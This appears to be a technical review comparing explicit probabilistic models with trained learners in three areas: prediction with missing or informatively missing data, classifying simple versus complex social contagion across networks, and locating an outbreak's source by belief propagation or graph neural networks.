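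They also ran simulations with 50 inputs, half of the values deleted, and 100,000 training cases. The best practical method was a network that learned imputation and prediction together. Its imputation layers, called NeuMiss, are based on the formula for estimating missing values from available ones, so they rely on an assumption about the inputs, not about how the outcome arises. The simulated inputs were Gaussian, which suits that formula and gave the network an advantage.

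Fitting a separate model to each pattern of missing inputs avoids the jumps but splits the data among the models. A logistic model that is right for complete data is generally not exactly right when inputs are missing. However, *When Pattern-by-Pattern Works* proves that a logistic model for each pattern comes within a few percentage points of the best prediction when the inputs within each pattern are Gaussian.

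On real tables, better imputation improves predictions only slightly. Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024), in *Imputation for prediction*, randomly deleted 20% or 50% of the values in 19 datasets and combined four imputation methods with three kinds of learner. An improvement of 0.1 in the R² of the filled-in values typically raised the R² of the predictions by 0.01 or less. For XGBoost, a boosted-tree program and the strongest learner in the study, the gain was about a quarter of that.

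Adding a *missingness indicator*, an extra yes-or-no input that marks whether a value is missing, helped more reliably, even though the deletions were random and so the indicator contained no information about the outcome. Le Morvan and Varoquaux suggest that it acts as a switch that lets the learner make the jumps described above. The benefit disappeared when they shuffled the indicators so that the learner knew how many values were missing but not which ones.

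### When a gap is evidence

Now suppose the fault tends to disable the strong sensor. The strong report is missing 80% of the time when the fault is present and 20% of the time when it is absent, so a missing report is four times as likely with a fault as without one. The positive weak report puts the odds of a fault at 1.5 to 1. The missing strong report raises them to 6 to 1, which is a probability of 6/7, or 0.86. A learner trained on such cases, with missing reports marked, can find this probability by counting. A joint model of the fault and the two reports that ignores why reports go missing still gives 0.60.

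The modeller can fix this by adding the two rates of loss to the model, estimating them from past cases where it is known whether there was a fault. The model then also gives 0.86. The original model described the fault and the sensors correctly but left out the process that determines what gets recorded.

A systematic gap can be uninformative. If the strong report goes missing more often when the weak one is negative, someone who already has the weak report learns nothing further from the gap, and 0.60 remains right. These data are missing at random, but *Prediction with Missing Data* proves that data can be missing at random and still have gaps that help predict the outcome. In the 80/20 example, the training data are missing at random under the standard definition, because the losses depend only on the fault, which the training data always record. One can therefore estimate the sensor's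 accuracy from the strong reports that arrive, 90% of which are right, but a gap still helps predict the fault.

If the sensor instead loses 80% of its positive reports and 20% of its negative ones, the data are missing not at random. The right probability after a gap and a positive weak report is now 0.81, and a learner can again find it by counting. The modeller is worse off than before, because only 69% of the strong reports that arrive when a fault is present are positive. Anyone who treats those reports as representative will underestimate how well the sensor detects faults. Correcting for this requires an assumption about the missing reports that cannot be confirmed from the records alone.

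Medical records contain gaps of this sort. *Prediction with Missing Data* found that, among 678 trauma patients in Bordeaux, a measure of low blood oxygen was missing for 33% of those who turned out to be severely injured and 14% of the rest. It is hard to guess in advance which group will have more missing values, because staff might equally have skipped the measurement in patients who looked stable.

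The paper compared separate models for each pattern of missing data with multiple imputation, which fills in several plausible values and pools the results. Separate models scored 0.165 and multiple imputation 0.228 on the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Predicting the overall rate of severe injury, 22%, for everybody would score 0.170, which is only slightly worse than the separate models and better than multiple imputation. Nearly all of the separate models' advantage came from patients with complete records, and for most of the rarer patterns the separate models did worse than multiple imputation. The study is good evidence that missing data are sometimes informative, but weak evidence about how best to use that information.

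A value can also be missing because it doesn't exist. Leng, Tsekhmistrenko and colleagues (2026), in *NANO*, give the example of the time since a company last contacted a customer whom it has never contacted. Averaging over possible values makes no sense here, so their encoding gives such entries their own symbol. For values that do exist, it accepts an estimate with a stated confidence. In the simplest version the weight on the estimate is

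$$\alpha=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2},$$

where τ² is how much the quantity varies before anyone supplies an estimate and σ² is the estimate's error variance. A worthless guess gets weight 0, the same as a gap, and an exact measurement gets weight 1. In tests on eleven datasets, one network trained with varying levels of confidence could use estimates of differing quality, and its predictions improved as the estimates became more reliable.

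### Pretrained models for tables

*TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that over the preceding year, pretrained networks such as TabPFN displaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors on standard benchmarks of small and medium size. These networks are trained in advance on many tables, most of them simulated. They then predict for a new table by taking its labelled rows as input, with no further fitting.

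Missing information harms some predictors more than others because they handle gaps differently. According to *Learning Patient Representations from Partial Observations through Reconstruction and Latent Prediction* (2026), TabPFN accepts missing values directly, while TabICLv2 and TabFM internally replace them with column averages and give the network no indication of which values were missing. In the study's hospital data, 78% to 94% of the entries were blank, so the researchers had to add up to 2,521 indicator columns marking which values were missing.

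A pretrained network can also learn to approximate marginalisation. *Nearly Optimal Bayesian Inference for Structural Missingness* (2026) introduced PFN-Flow, which is designed to average over missing values in a single pass. On datasets with values missing completely at random, it performed about as well as TabPFN, a general pretrained model, whether more or less than 10% of the values were missing. This gives some support to the view that broad training can replace explicit structure, although random gaps are the easiest kind to handle.

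### When the pattern of gaps changes

A learner that uses missing values as evidence depends on the process that causes them staying the same. Suppose someone trains it where the strong sensor fails in 80% of cases with a fault and 20% of cases without one, and then installs it elsewhere. The table gives its prediction when the weak sensor's report is positive and the strong sensor's is missing.

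| Strong report missing with a fault / without | Right probability | Model that ignores why reports are missing | Learner trained at 80% / 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 20% / 80% | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.86 |

The model that ignores the gaps is wrong in two of the three places, but its error is always smaller than the learner's error in the last one. *Prediction with Missing Data* describes the choice as a trade-off between extra information and the risk that it will mislead. A change in the pattern of gaps doesn't affect the probability that ignores them, but estimating that probability takes stronger assumptions because the training data don't include the missing values.

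Changes of this kind are likely in medicine. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* discusses a model that uses the absence of a cholesterol test as a clue. If the model runs unseen inside a record system, doctors may keep ordering tests as before. But if it is a printed score chart, they can see that it includes cholesterol and may start measuring it for everyone, so the model would lose that clue.

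Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, show that missing values are much safer when the records mark them. If every gap is marked, and the gaps are either random or depend only on inputs that are always available, a change in their frequency is a covariate shift and the best predictor stays the same. If the gaps are unmarked, the best predictor can change. At one American healthcare provider, only 40.5% of 121,329 adults had a record of COVID-19 vaccination, although the true share in the region was between 76% and 90%. Most of the adults without a record had therefore been vaccinated, and a new question on the intake form would have suddenly changed the data without any change in the patients.

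Zhou and colleagues also prove that an unadjusted linear predictor can then do arbitrarily worse than always guessing the average. In their example, two inputs have large effects that mostly cancel. If one input's values are replaced by zeros without being flagged, nothing offsets the effect of the other. For values lost at random, they derive a correction that uses only how often each input is non-zero in the old and new settings, so it needs no outcomes from the new setting.

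Tests on real tables confirm that the damage can be large. *Data Language Models* (2026) deleted values at random from the test cases of 15 datasets. It measured AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, for which guessing scores 0.5. With 70% of the values deleted, XGBoost fell from 0.92 to 0.64 when column averages filled the gaps, while *MIRRAMS* (2025), a method designed for changes in missingness, fell from 0.93 to 0.81. Some loss is unavoidable because the deleted values contained information, but the MIRRAMS result shows that more than half of XGBoost's loss was avoidable. Schema-1, a pretrained model that *Data Language Models* introduces, did better with 70% of the values missing than any other system did with 50% missing.

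Salvador, Sequeira and Cardoso (2026), in *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?*, changed the share of missing values between training and testing on 36 datasets. Five standard imputation methods kept 69% to 70% of the accuracy possible with complete data, while a network that learned imputation and prediction together kept 82%. One of the five, the pretrained imputation model TabImpute from *One Pipeline, Many Transformers* (2025), did slightly worse than filling gaps with column averages.

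The joint network's advantage depended on the size of the change. When missingness rose from 30% in training to 50% in testing, it beat the best standard method on 82% of comparisons, by 14 percentage points on average. When missingness rose only from 10% to 30%, it won 25% of comparisons and was 1.5 points worse on average. It also tended to lose when the test data were missing at random in the technical sense. These experiments compare flexible learners with one another, and they show that a learner's training and its treatment of gaps can greatly reduce the harm from missing inputs. They don't show how close a flexible learner comes to a correct joint model, because none of them includes a model of the process that produced the data.

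## Can a classifier of social contagion be trained on one network and used on another?

A classifier of social contagion can be trained on one network and used on another, at least in simulations, if it relies on a measurement that means the same thing on both. In one test, a classifier that measures how a behaviour travels around loops of contacts was right at least 90% of the time on a network it wasn't trained on. An older classifier, based on how early well-connected people adopt, was right about 60% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Both use a single number that a person can understand, so the difference can't come from one being smaller or easier to understand.

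The task is to decide, from a record of who adopted a behaviour and when, whether simple or complex contagion produced it. The answer matters to anyone trying to encourage or stop the spread. For example, Andres and colleagues note that links between separate communities help simple contagion but slow complex contagion. Nobody knows the true mechanism behind most real records, so researchers simulate each kind of contagion on a network and train classifiers on the results. Even a flexible learner such as a random forest then depends on a mechanistic model for its training data.

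### Who adopts first

People with many contacts have more chances to catch a simple contagion, so they tend to adopt early. In threshold contagion, people adopt once a set fraction of their contacts have adopted, so having more contacts gives no such head start. In *Distinguishing simple and complex contagion processes on networks*, Cencetti and colleagues therefore first measure the rank correlation between the order in which people adopt and their number of contacts. It is −1 if the best-connected people always adopt first and close to 0 if the two are unrelated. Simple contagion gave only negative values, while threshold contagion mostly gave values around zero.

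On a workplace contact network of 217 people, this number alone separated threshold contagions from the others with an AUC of 0.95. The others included contagions that spread through groups of three or more people as well as through pairs. To recognise those, Cencetti and colleagues added three correlations that account for how many three-person groups each person belongs to, and gave all four to a random forest. When they trained and tested the forest on the same network, it distinguished simple, threshold and group contagions with an accuracy of 0.75 to 0.96, depending on which of nine networks they used.

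The method's accuracy stayed above 0.7 when only a random 20% of people were visible, because deleting points at random leaves a correlation roughly unchanged. That result assumes the observer knows how many contacts each visible person really has. If the observer can count only visible contacts, about half the people must be visible to keep accuracy above 0.7 on every network. Seeing only the earliest adopters reduces accuracy more than seeing the same number of people chosen at random, because the shift from well-connected to poorly connected adopters emerges over the whole course of the spread.

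A change of network is much harder to cope with. Cencetti and colleagues trained the forest on one network and tested it on another, for all 72 combinations. Accuracy ranged from 0.09 to 0.84 and exceeded 0.7 in only 16 of them. Guessing among the three types of contagion would give about 0.33. The 0.09 came from pairing a university campus with an elementary school in Utah, and swapping their roles gave 0.29. A score as far below chance as 0.09 can't come from a lack of information alone. The correlations still differed between types of contagion on the new network, but their values matched those of the wrong types on the old one.

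If everyone on the new network has between nine and eleven contacts, the best-connected people adopt hardly any earlier than the rest, so even simple contagion gives a correlation near zero. A classifier trained on a network with a few very popular people would misclassify this as threshold contagion.

Training on more networks did not solve the problem. When the forest was trained on eight networks and tested on the ninth, its accuracy was between 0.51 and 0.81. For nearly every test network, a forest trained on only the best one of the eight would have been at least as accurate. Eight networks is not many, so this is weak evidence against the view that broad training can replace built-in assumptions. But it suggests that the similarity of the training networks to the new one matters more than their number.

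Cencetti and colleagues therefore tried building similar networks. They assumed that an observer didn't have the full map of the new network but knew how many contacts and three-person groups people had and, in some versions, which larger groups they belonged to, such as school classes. They generated artificial networks with these properties, simulated contagions on them and trained the forest on the results. The forest then scored 0.85 on the real workplace network, compared with 0.90 after training on the workplace itself. Matching the numbers of contacts mattered most at the hospital, while matching the groups mattered most on the campus. This is retraining rather than transfer, but it needs no record of an earlier contagion on the new network, because the simulated contagions supply the examples.

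### How long a contagion takes to get around a loop

Shamsaddini and Rahimian (2025), in *Extended Persistent Homology Distinguishes Simple and Complex Contagions with High Accuracy*, use a different measurement. A loop is a chain of contacts that returns to where it began, and the shortest is a triangle of three people who all know each other. If T(v) is the step at which person v adopted, the "contagion length" of a loop C is the time between its first and last adoptions:

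$$L(C)=\max_{v\in C}T(v)-\min_{v\in C}T(v).$$

People who never adopt get the number L + 1, where L is the last step in which anyone adopted. In a ring of eight people who always pass the behaviour on at once, a contagion that starts with one person reaches the person opposite after four steps, so L is 4, half the number of people. When transmission is less reliable, the contagion takes longer to spread, and L can be large even in a triangle.

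The difference between the two kinds of contagion is clearest in a triangle of friends. Suppose two of them have adopted. Under complex contagion, where people adopt once two contacts have, the third friend adopts in the next step. Under simple contagion with a 3% chance per contact, the third friend has a 5.9% chance of adopting at each step and takes 17 steps on average. Complex contagion should therefore tend to give smaller values of L, and in the simulations it generally did.

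A real network has far too many loops to measure them all, and most are combinations of others. *Extended persistent homology*, a method from topology, selects a set of independent loops and measures them in two passes:

1. Start with an empty network and add people in reverse order, from the last adopter to the first, along with their links to people already present. Note when each independent loop closes, which happens when its earliest adopter joins.
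2. Take the complete network and merge people into a single point, from the first adopter to the last. Note when each loop has vanished into that point, which happens when its latest adopter is merged.
3. The gap between the two times is the loop's L. Average it over all the loops.

The second pass also deals with contagions that start in several places. If three people on a large loop start with the behaviour, merging them splits the loop into smaller loops, and the behaviour travels around each one separately.

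The classifier's only input is the average. Shamsaddini and Rahimian simulated contagions on three networks, which were emails among 1,005 researchers, face-to-face meetings of 403 people at a conference, and interactions among 591 people at a school in Utah. They trained the classifier on two networks combined and tested it on the third. It stayed at least 90% accurate, while a classifier using the correlation between adoption order and number of contacts was about 60% accurate.

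Their classifier also works when some people are missing from the data. With data on about 40% of people, chosen at random, its accuracy was above 80% on all three networks. With data on 60%, it kept most of its predictive power.

On a single network, researchers can also use the same average to estimate a contagion's parameters. In simulations on the email network, it gave the exact threshold when the threshold was between two and five contacts. These estimates did not transfer, because the curve that relates the average to the threshold, or to the chance of transmission, differs between networks. Shamsaddini and Rahimian therefore could not pool the data from all three networks to fit one curve. Slow loops indicated simple contagion on all three, but the same average, say 20 steps, could correspond to different transmission rates on different networks.

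### How fair was the comparison?

Part of the older method's poor result probably comes from a change in the contagion. Cencetti and colleagues define the adoption threshold as a fraction of a person's contacts, whereas Shamsaddini and Rahimian define it as a fixed number. Suppose 5% of everyone's contacts have adopted. Someone with 100 contacts then has five adopters among them and passes a threshold of two, while someone with 20 contacts has one and does not. With a threshold of 10%, neither would adopt. Under a fixed number, well-connected people therefore tend to adopt early in complex contagion as well as in simple contagion, which makes the correlation less useful for telling the two apart.

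The choice of networks may also have helped. The three networks in the newer test did not include the university campus, which was involved in all five of Cencetti and colleagues' transfers that scored below 0.33.

Unlike the correlation, the loop measurement has the weakness of depending on how fast the contagion spreads. For simple contagion, Shamsaddini and Rahimian found that the average L falls roughly in proportion to 1/q, where q is the chance of transmission per contact, and they tested values of q from 0.02 to 0.05. A much faster simple contagion might have loops as quick as those of a complex one. With real data, researchers also have to decide whether a step is an hour or a day, and that choice changes every L. The correlation would stay the same because it uses only the order of adoptions.

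Complex contagion can also be hard for any method to recognise. In these simulations, people occasionally adopted without reaching the threshold. When the threshold was seven contacts or more, hardly anybody reached it, so most adoptions happened this way and the two types of contagion looked alike.

### An explicit likelihood against a random forest

The classifiers above assign one label to a whole contagion. Andres and colleagues let the mechanism differ from person to person, and classify each adoption as simple, complex or spontaneous, where spontaneous means that the person adopted without influence from contacts, for instance after seeing an advertisement. They use only the histories of the person and their direct contacts, so they don't need a map of the network. Their task can be used to compare a model-based predictor with a flexible learner.

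The model-based method calculates the probability of a person's history under each mechanism by multiplying the probabilities of what the person did at each step, then picks the mechanism with the highest result. For example, a person has four contacts. One contact adopts, a second adopts five steps later, and the person adopts in the next step. Under complex contagion with a threshold of φ = 0.4, this history has probability 1, because one adopter in four is below the threshold and two in four are above it. Under simple contagion with β = 0.1, the probability of not adopting for five steps with one adopting contact is 0.9⁵, and the probability of then adopting with two is 0.19. The product is about 0.11, so the method picks complex contagion.

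If the person had adopted one step later, the threshold model would assign probability 0 to the history, because anyone above the threshold adopts at once. The method would then pick simple contagion instead.

The random forest instead uses eight inputs for each adoption, including the number of contacts, the share who had already adopted, and the times since the first and most recent of those contacts adopted. On simulated networks of 1,000 people, the likelihood method, given β, φ and the rate of spontaneous adoption, had a mean accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.82 for the forest and 0.33 for guessing. The forest had equivalent information, because Andres and colleagues trained 25 forests, one for each combination of β and φ, on 18,000 simulated adoptions each.

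When the parameters were unknown, the likelihood method fell to 0.69, and a single forest trained on all the combinations did slightly better. The likelihood method had to estimate each person's parameters from one adoption. It set β to one divided by the number of times contacts had exposed the person to the behaviour, and φ to the share of contacts who had adopted by then. If somebody adopts right after their first contact does, the estimate of β is 1, and simple contagion fits about as well as a threshold. The forest gained mostly by recognising complex adoptions that the likelihood method had labelled simple.

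An explicit method might do better than 0.69 if it marginalised over the plausible values of β and φ instead of treating one rough estimate as the truth. But the experiment shows that the likelihood method's lead depended on information that nobody has in practice.

Andres and colleagues repeated these experiments on other kinds of artificial network, including some with very popular people and some with separate communities, and got very similar results. This suggests that measurements of a person and their contacts may depend less on the network's overall shape than the correlation does, although it doesn't test whether a classifier trained on one kind of network works on another.

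Their most realistic simulation uses a sample of 100,000 people from Twitter's follower network. People post at different rates, and someone who adopts doesn't show it until their next post. The likelihood is no longer feasible to compute, but the simulation can still produce labelled examples. A forest trained on them reached 0.71. (In an earlier version, Andres and colleagues reported 0.72.) The delays made the time since the latest contact adopted less useful, while the number of contacts became more useful.

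The forest has an advantage here because it needs only a simulation of the mechanism, not a formula for the probability of each history. It still depends on the designer's assumptions, which shape its training examples.

### Real adoptions, where nobody knows the answer

Andres and colleagues then studied #GiletsJaunes, the hashtag of France's yellow-vest protests, using tweets from 8,527 people interested in French politics and the accounts they followed. They first applied their two methods for unknown parameters, both of which assume no delays. The table shows how many adoptions each method assigned to each mechanism.

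| Method | Simple | Complex | Spontaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 970 | 349 | 4,955 |
| Likelihood | 4,440 | 1,447 | 387 |

The forest classified 79% of adoptions as spontaneous, while the likelihood method classified 71% as simple. There is no ground truth to show which is closer. Andres and colleagues attribute the disagreement to delays that neither method models. Both assume that a complex adoption happens exactly one step after a contact adopts, but people on Twitter may not post for some time after being persuaded.

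Forests trained on the simulation with delays labeled most adoptions as simple, and spontaneous adoption became the rarest label. The tweets and the type of learner were the same as before, but the training examples came from a different simulation. The learner's flexibility did not protect it from this misspecification. Andres and colleagues suggest testing whether such labels help predict when people will adopt in future, but leave that for later work.

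Quelle, Denker and colleagues (2025), in *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration*, applied this approach to academics who opened accounts on Bluesky, a rival to Twitter. They added a fourth mechanism, outside shocks such as the American election of November 2024, and trained a classifier on simulated adoptions. It labelled 63.6% of 49,510 moves as simple contagion, 31.8% as responses to shocks and 3.6% as complex contagion.

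They also calculated the correlation between adoption order and number of contacts, which was −0.21, and took it as independent confirmation. A negative correlation fits simple contagion, but typical values vary between networks, so it is hard to tell how strong this evidence is. Popular users may also have moved early for other reasons, which could produce a negative correlation without any contagion. Academics who joined while Bluesky required an invitation had 59% more Twitter followers than those who joined later.

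Quelle and colleagues have better evidence that people influenced each other. After a court suspended Twitter in Brazil in August 2024, academics in other countries became more likely to join Bluesky if they followed Brazilians. In a separate comparison of similar academics, having a contact who had moved the day before more than doubled the chance of moving. Neither result depends on a simulated training set, but they don't identify the mechanism, because one more contact can also push somebody over a threshold.

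Differences between people can make the labels misleading. Tang, Kaiser and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent contagion complexity*, simulated simple contagion among 256 people in two largely separate communities, with β = 0.01 in one and 0.04 in the other. People with many adopting contacts were mostly in the second community, where the behaviour spread faster. In the extreme case, if everyone with one adopting contact were in the first community and everyone with ten were in the second, the chance of adoption would rise from 1% to 34%. With β = 0.01 for everyone, ten adopting contacts would give only a 10% chance, so fitting one rule to the whole population would make simple contagion look like reinforcement.

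The effect vanished when the two values of β were scattered at random across the communities. The same two kinds of people can therefore produce a curve that looks simple on one network and complex on another. Tang and colleagues could tell a mixture of simple contagions from a complex one by fitting the rules to some of the people and checking whether two rules predicted the others' behaviour better than one. They did this in simulations with a fully known network, and nobody has yet identified such a mixture in real records. For contagion through groups, the review *Spreading Dynamics on Higher-Order Networks* (2026) reports that researchers still have no standard way to infer the mechanism from records over time.

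## Does explicit inference or a trained network better find the source of an outbreak?

Neither is better on every contact network. In a comparison published in November 2026, explicit inference found the source more often on four of eight networks, a trained graph neural network did so on three, and the two tied on one. Explicit inference calculated with a correct model of how the disease spreads, and the neural network learned from outbreaks simulated with the same model. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about how either method performs when the mechanism of spread is unknown.

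### Who was infected first?

*Source detection* means finding where an outbreak began when the mechanism of spread is given. An investigator has a contact network and a snapshot of who is infected at one moment, and looks for the person who was infected first. *Source Detection in Complex Networks* (Zhan, Ke and colleagues, 2026) points out that this may not be the first person diagnosed, because diagnosis can come long after infection and some cases are never recorded.

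In the usual model, each person is susceptible, infected or recovered. An infected person passes the disease to a susceptible person with probability β at each contact, and recovers with probability μ in each time step. Recovered people are immune.

The timing of contacts rules out some possible sources. Suppose A met B on Monday, B met C on Tuesday, and there were no other meetings. The disease could have travelled from A to C but not from C to A, so if all three are infected, C can't be the source.

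Often, more than one person could have been the source. If two people met only each other and both are infected, no method can tell who was infected first. Most methods therefore give each person a probability of being the source. *Finding Patient Zero* (2020), one of the first works to apply graph neural networks (GNNs) to this problem, derives upper limits on any method's accuracy in networks with loops. It also shows that finding the source becomes hard once an outbreak has lasted beyond a certain time.

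### Belief propagation, step by step

*Belief propagation* calculates these probabilities from the spreading model, without training. *Bayesian inference of epidemics on networks via Belief Propagation* (2013) applied it to outbreaks, and later work adapted it to networks with timed contacts.

The method starts from everything the snapshot leaves out: the time t at which each person was infected, the delay g before each recovery, and the time q at which each person would first pass the disease to each contact. Brack, Sterchi and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Patient Zero in Temporal Contact Networks*, write the probability of a complete hidden history, given the snapshot x, as

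$$P(\mathbf t,\mathbf g,\mathbf q\mid \mathbf x)\;\propto\;\prod_{v}\zeta_v\,\phi_v\,\mathcal G_v\prod_{(v,u)}\omega_{vu}\,\omega_{uv}.$$

The factor ζ is 1 if a person's infection and recovery times match their state in the snapshot, and 0 otherwise. The factor φ is 1 if the person was the source or was infected by whichever contact transmitted first. The other two factors are probabilities from the spreading model. 𝒢 is the probability of the recovery delay, and ω is the probability of the transmission time, which must be a time when the two people were actually in contact.

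Marginalising over the hidden times, which means adding up the probabilities of all histories in which a given person was infected first, would give the probability that this person was the source. There are far too many histories to list, so belief propagation breaks the sum into local pieces called *messages*. A message from one person to another is a list of numbers, one for each possible timing, that summarises the evidence on the sender's side of the network.

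For example, in a chain of three people, A meets B and B meets C once a day for two days. Each contact transmits the disease with probability 0.5, people can infect others from the day after they catch it, and nobody recovers. One person is infected at the start. After the second day, A and B are infected and C is not.

| When B was infected | Message from A | Message from C | Product | Probability |
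|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 27% |
| Day 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 36% |
| Day 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 36% |

The message from A gives the chance of the events on A's side. If B was the source, A had to catch the disease within two days, which has probability 0.75. If B caught it on day 2, A was the source and failed to infect B on day 1 but succeeded on day 2, which has probability 0.25. The message from C gives the chance that C escaped infection. Multiplying the two messages and rescaling the products gives the last column. The probability that the source was B is 27%, and the probability that it was A is 73%. B is less likely partly because C is uninfected, and B would have had two chances to infect C.

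In a larger network, each person's message to a contact combines the messages received from their other contacts. The algorithm updates all the messages repeatedly until they stop changing. On a tree, which is a network without loops, the resulting probabilities are exact.

The calculation is approximate when the contact network contains loops. In a triangle of contacts, evidence from one person reaches another both directly and through the third. The calculation treats these two messages as independent, so it counts the same evidence twice. The messages may also fail to converge, so Brack and colleagues stopped the calculation after 50 rounds.

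### A graph neural network trained on simulated outbreaks

The *Backtracking Network* is a GNN that Ru and colleagues designed in 2023 for networks with timed contacts. Its input for each person is the state in the snapshot. For each pair of people who ever met, it also takes a list with one entry per time step, which is 1 if they were in contact then and 0 if not. Each layer updates the numbers e for pairs and then the numbers h for people:

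$$e_{vu}^{(\ell+1)}=f_{\text{edge}}\big(e_{vu}^{(\ell)},\,h_u^{(\ell)}\big),\qquad h_v^{(\ell+1)}=f_{\text{node}}\big(h_v^{(\ell)}\big)+\sum_{u}e_{vu}^{(\ell+1)}.$$

Both functions are small neural networks, and the sum runs over v's contacts. After five layers, a final step turns each person's numbers into a score, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

The network learns from its training data how a disease spreads, because the designer doesn't write this into these equations. Brack and colleagues simulated 100 outbreaks starting from each person, then trained the network to identify the source from the final snapshot of each outbreak.

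Sterchi, Brack and Hilfiker (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks for Source Detection*, reject the label "model-agnostic", which several earlier papers apply to such networks to mean that they need no assumptions about the spreading process. They argue that the training simulations supply those assumptions, as they did for the contagion classifiers. A network trained on outbreaks of the three-state model assumes the same mechanism as belief propagation, but in a form that is harder to inspect.

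The simulations also contain an assumption about likely sources. Zhan and colleagues warn that a network trained on simulations in which every person is the source equally often can give misleading probabilities if real outbreaks mostly begin with a few easily reached people. Belief propagation needs the same information, but takes it as an explicit prior probability for each person.

### Eight networks and three rates of spread

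Brack and colleagues compared seven methods on eight networks of real contacts, ranging from 19 baboons grooming one another to 2,133 Brazilian sex workers and their clients. They simulated the outbreaks, so they knew the true sources. For each network they chose three values of β to give *reproduction numbers* of 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5. The reproduction number is the average number of individuals one case infects when everyone else is susceptible.

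They tested each setting on roughly 8,000 to 12,000 snapshots and mainly reported *top-5 accuracy*, which is how often the true source was among a method's five most likely candidates. Every method that uses the spreading parameters was given their correct values. The table gives the results for a reproduction number of 2.5. "Clustering" is how often two contacts of the same individual have also met each other, and "guessing" means choosing at random among individuals who could have been the source.

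| Network | Individuals | Clustering | Guessing | Backtracking Network | Belief propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baboon troop | 19 | 0.58 | 59.1% | 68.0% | 75.5% |
| Village in Malawi | 82 | 0.37 | 29.1% | 49.7% | 42.6% |
| Boston students | 87 | 0.60 | 40.3% | 59.8% | 53.5% |
| Office in France | 91 | 0.36 | 40.0% | 65.1% | 64.0% |
| New York check-ins | 508 | 0.31 | 85.6% | 98.7% | 99.1% |
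| Copenhagen students | 676 | 0.41 | 42.1% | 47.6% | 45.4% |
| Tokyo check-ins | 886 | 0.20 | 76.1% | 97.5% | 98.1% |
| Brazilian escorts | 2,133 | 0.00 | 69.4% | 96.7% | 99.2% |

Across 24 combinations of network and reproduction number, belief propagation came first in 12 and the Backtracking Network in 10. They tied in one, and a simpler GNN came first in the remaining one.

Small outbreaks inflate all these scores, because any method will place the source in its top five if no more than five people are infected. At a reproduction number of 1.5, 57% to 74% of outbreaks were this small. The error rates are more informative. On the escort network, the two methods' scores differ by 2.5 points, but the Backtracking Network missed the source about four times as often as belief propagation (3.3% of outbreaks versus 0.8%).

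In Malawi, belief propagation scored seven points lower than the GNN, even though it used the model that generated the outbreaks, with the correct parameters. Exact probabilities from that model would give the best possible average top-5 accuracy, so belief propagation must have lost at least seven points through the way it calculates. Loops in the contact network are the most likely cause, but settings may also have contributed. For example, Brack and colleagues gave each person a 1% prior chance of being the source regardless of the network's size. Even a plain neural network that received the snapshot without any map of the contacts scored 47.2% in Malawi, compared with 42.6% for belief propagation.

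Loops would also explain why, with the baboons left out, belief propagation did better on the three networks with the least clustering and the GNN did better on the four with the most. Brack and colleagues call this preliminary because they have only eight networks. The baboons may be an exception because the troop is small. With 100 simulations per animal, the GNN had 1,900 snapshots for training and validation, compared with 67,600 for the Copenhagen students.

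### Why multiplying separate probabilities gives overconfident answers

For each candidate source, three of the other methods estimate every person's chance of being susceptible, infected or recovered at the time of the snapshot. To simplify the calculation, they treat these states as independent once the source is fixed and multiply the probabilities of the observed states.

People who meet often tend to be infected together, so their states are not independent. Suppose X and Y are equally likely beforehand to be the source, and ten members of a household always catch the disease together, with probability 0.6 if X was the source and 0.4 if Y was. If all ten are infected, X is 1.5 times as likely as Y to be the source, so X's probability is 60%. Multiplying ten separate probabilities, as if the infections were independent, counts this evidence ten times. The ratio becomes 1.5¹⁰, or about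 58, and X's probability rises to 98%.

More accurate probabilities for each person don't fix this. *Dynamic message passing*, one of the three methods, calculates them exactly on trees, but Zhan and colleagues point out that multiplying them still doesn't generally give the probability of the whole snapshot. In the three-person chain above, multiplying the exact probabilities would give A a 75% chance of being the source instead of 73%. The error is small because the chain has so few people.

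A second method, *Monte Carlo mean-field*, estimates each person's probabilities by averaging simulated outbreaks. When Brack and colleagues added simulations, its accuracy soon stopped improving, because more simulations don't reduce the error from multiplying those probabilities together. The other two methods overestimate how many people will be infected, yet they found the source slightly more often than Monte Carlo mean-field on most networks. Brack and colleagues suspect that the overestimates happen to suit large outbreaks.

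The three methods' overconfidence is clear from their *Brier scores*, which penalise putting high probability on the wrong person. By this measure, they sometimes did worse than giving every candidate the same probability. Belief propagation and the Backtracking Network were fairly well calibrated.

### How much training does the GNN need?

Belief propagation needs no training outbreaks. Brack and colleagues tested how much the learners depend on them by varying the number of simulations from 5 to 10,000 per individual on the four smallest networks. With few simulations, the Backtracking Network was inaccurate and its results varied a lot between training runs. It also gained the most from additional data, so the main comparison, which used 100 simulations per individual, may understate how accurate it can be.

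The GNN did not learn steadily with its original settings on the baboon, Boston and Copenhagen networks, so Brack and colleagues had to update its weights after every four or eight snapshots instead of every 128.

The two simpler learners show that a built-in assumption can help when training data are scarce but limit performance when there are more. One was a GNN that was given a map of who had ever met, but not when. The other was the plain neural network, which had no contact map. The GNN did better with few simulations, but the plain network overtook it as the number grew. Brack and colleagues speculate that the plain network gradually learned the pattern of contacts from the examples, while the GNN's map limited it by leaving out the order of meetings. The map remained useful on the large escort network, where, with 100 simulations per person, the GNN scored 91.1% and the plain network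 86.6%.

### When only some people's states are known

Brack and colleagues next hid the states of randomly chosen people on the same four networks, until only 10% were visible. For each hidden person, belief propagation drops the requirement that infection and recovery times fit an observed state. The researchers trained the GNN on snapshots with the same share of states hidden.

Both methods generally stayed accurate, but belief propagation's accuracy fell quickly in Malawi. The GNN might have done even better if it had been trained with the same people hidden as in the snapshot, which would be possible in a real outbreak. Here, the hidden people varied from one training example to the next.

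The *soft margin estimator*, a form of simulation matching, simulates many outbreaks from each candidate source and favours candidates whose outbreaks overlap most with the infected and recovered people in the snapshot. It was mediocre with complete snapshots but, surprisingly, competitive with the two best methods when few people were visible.

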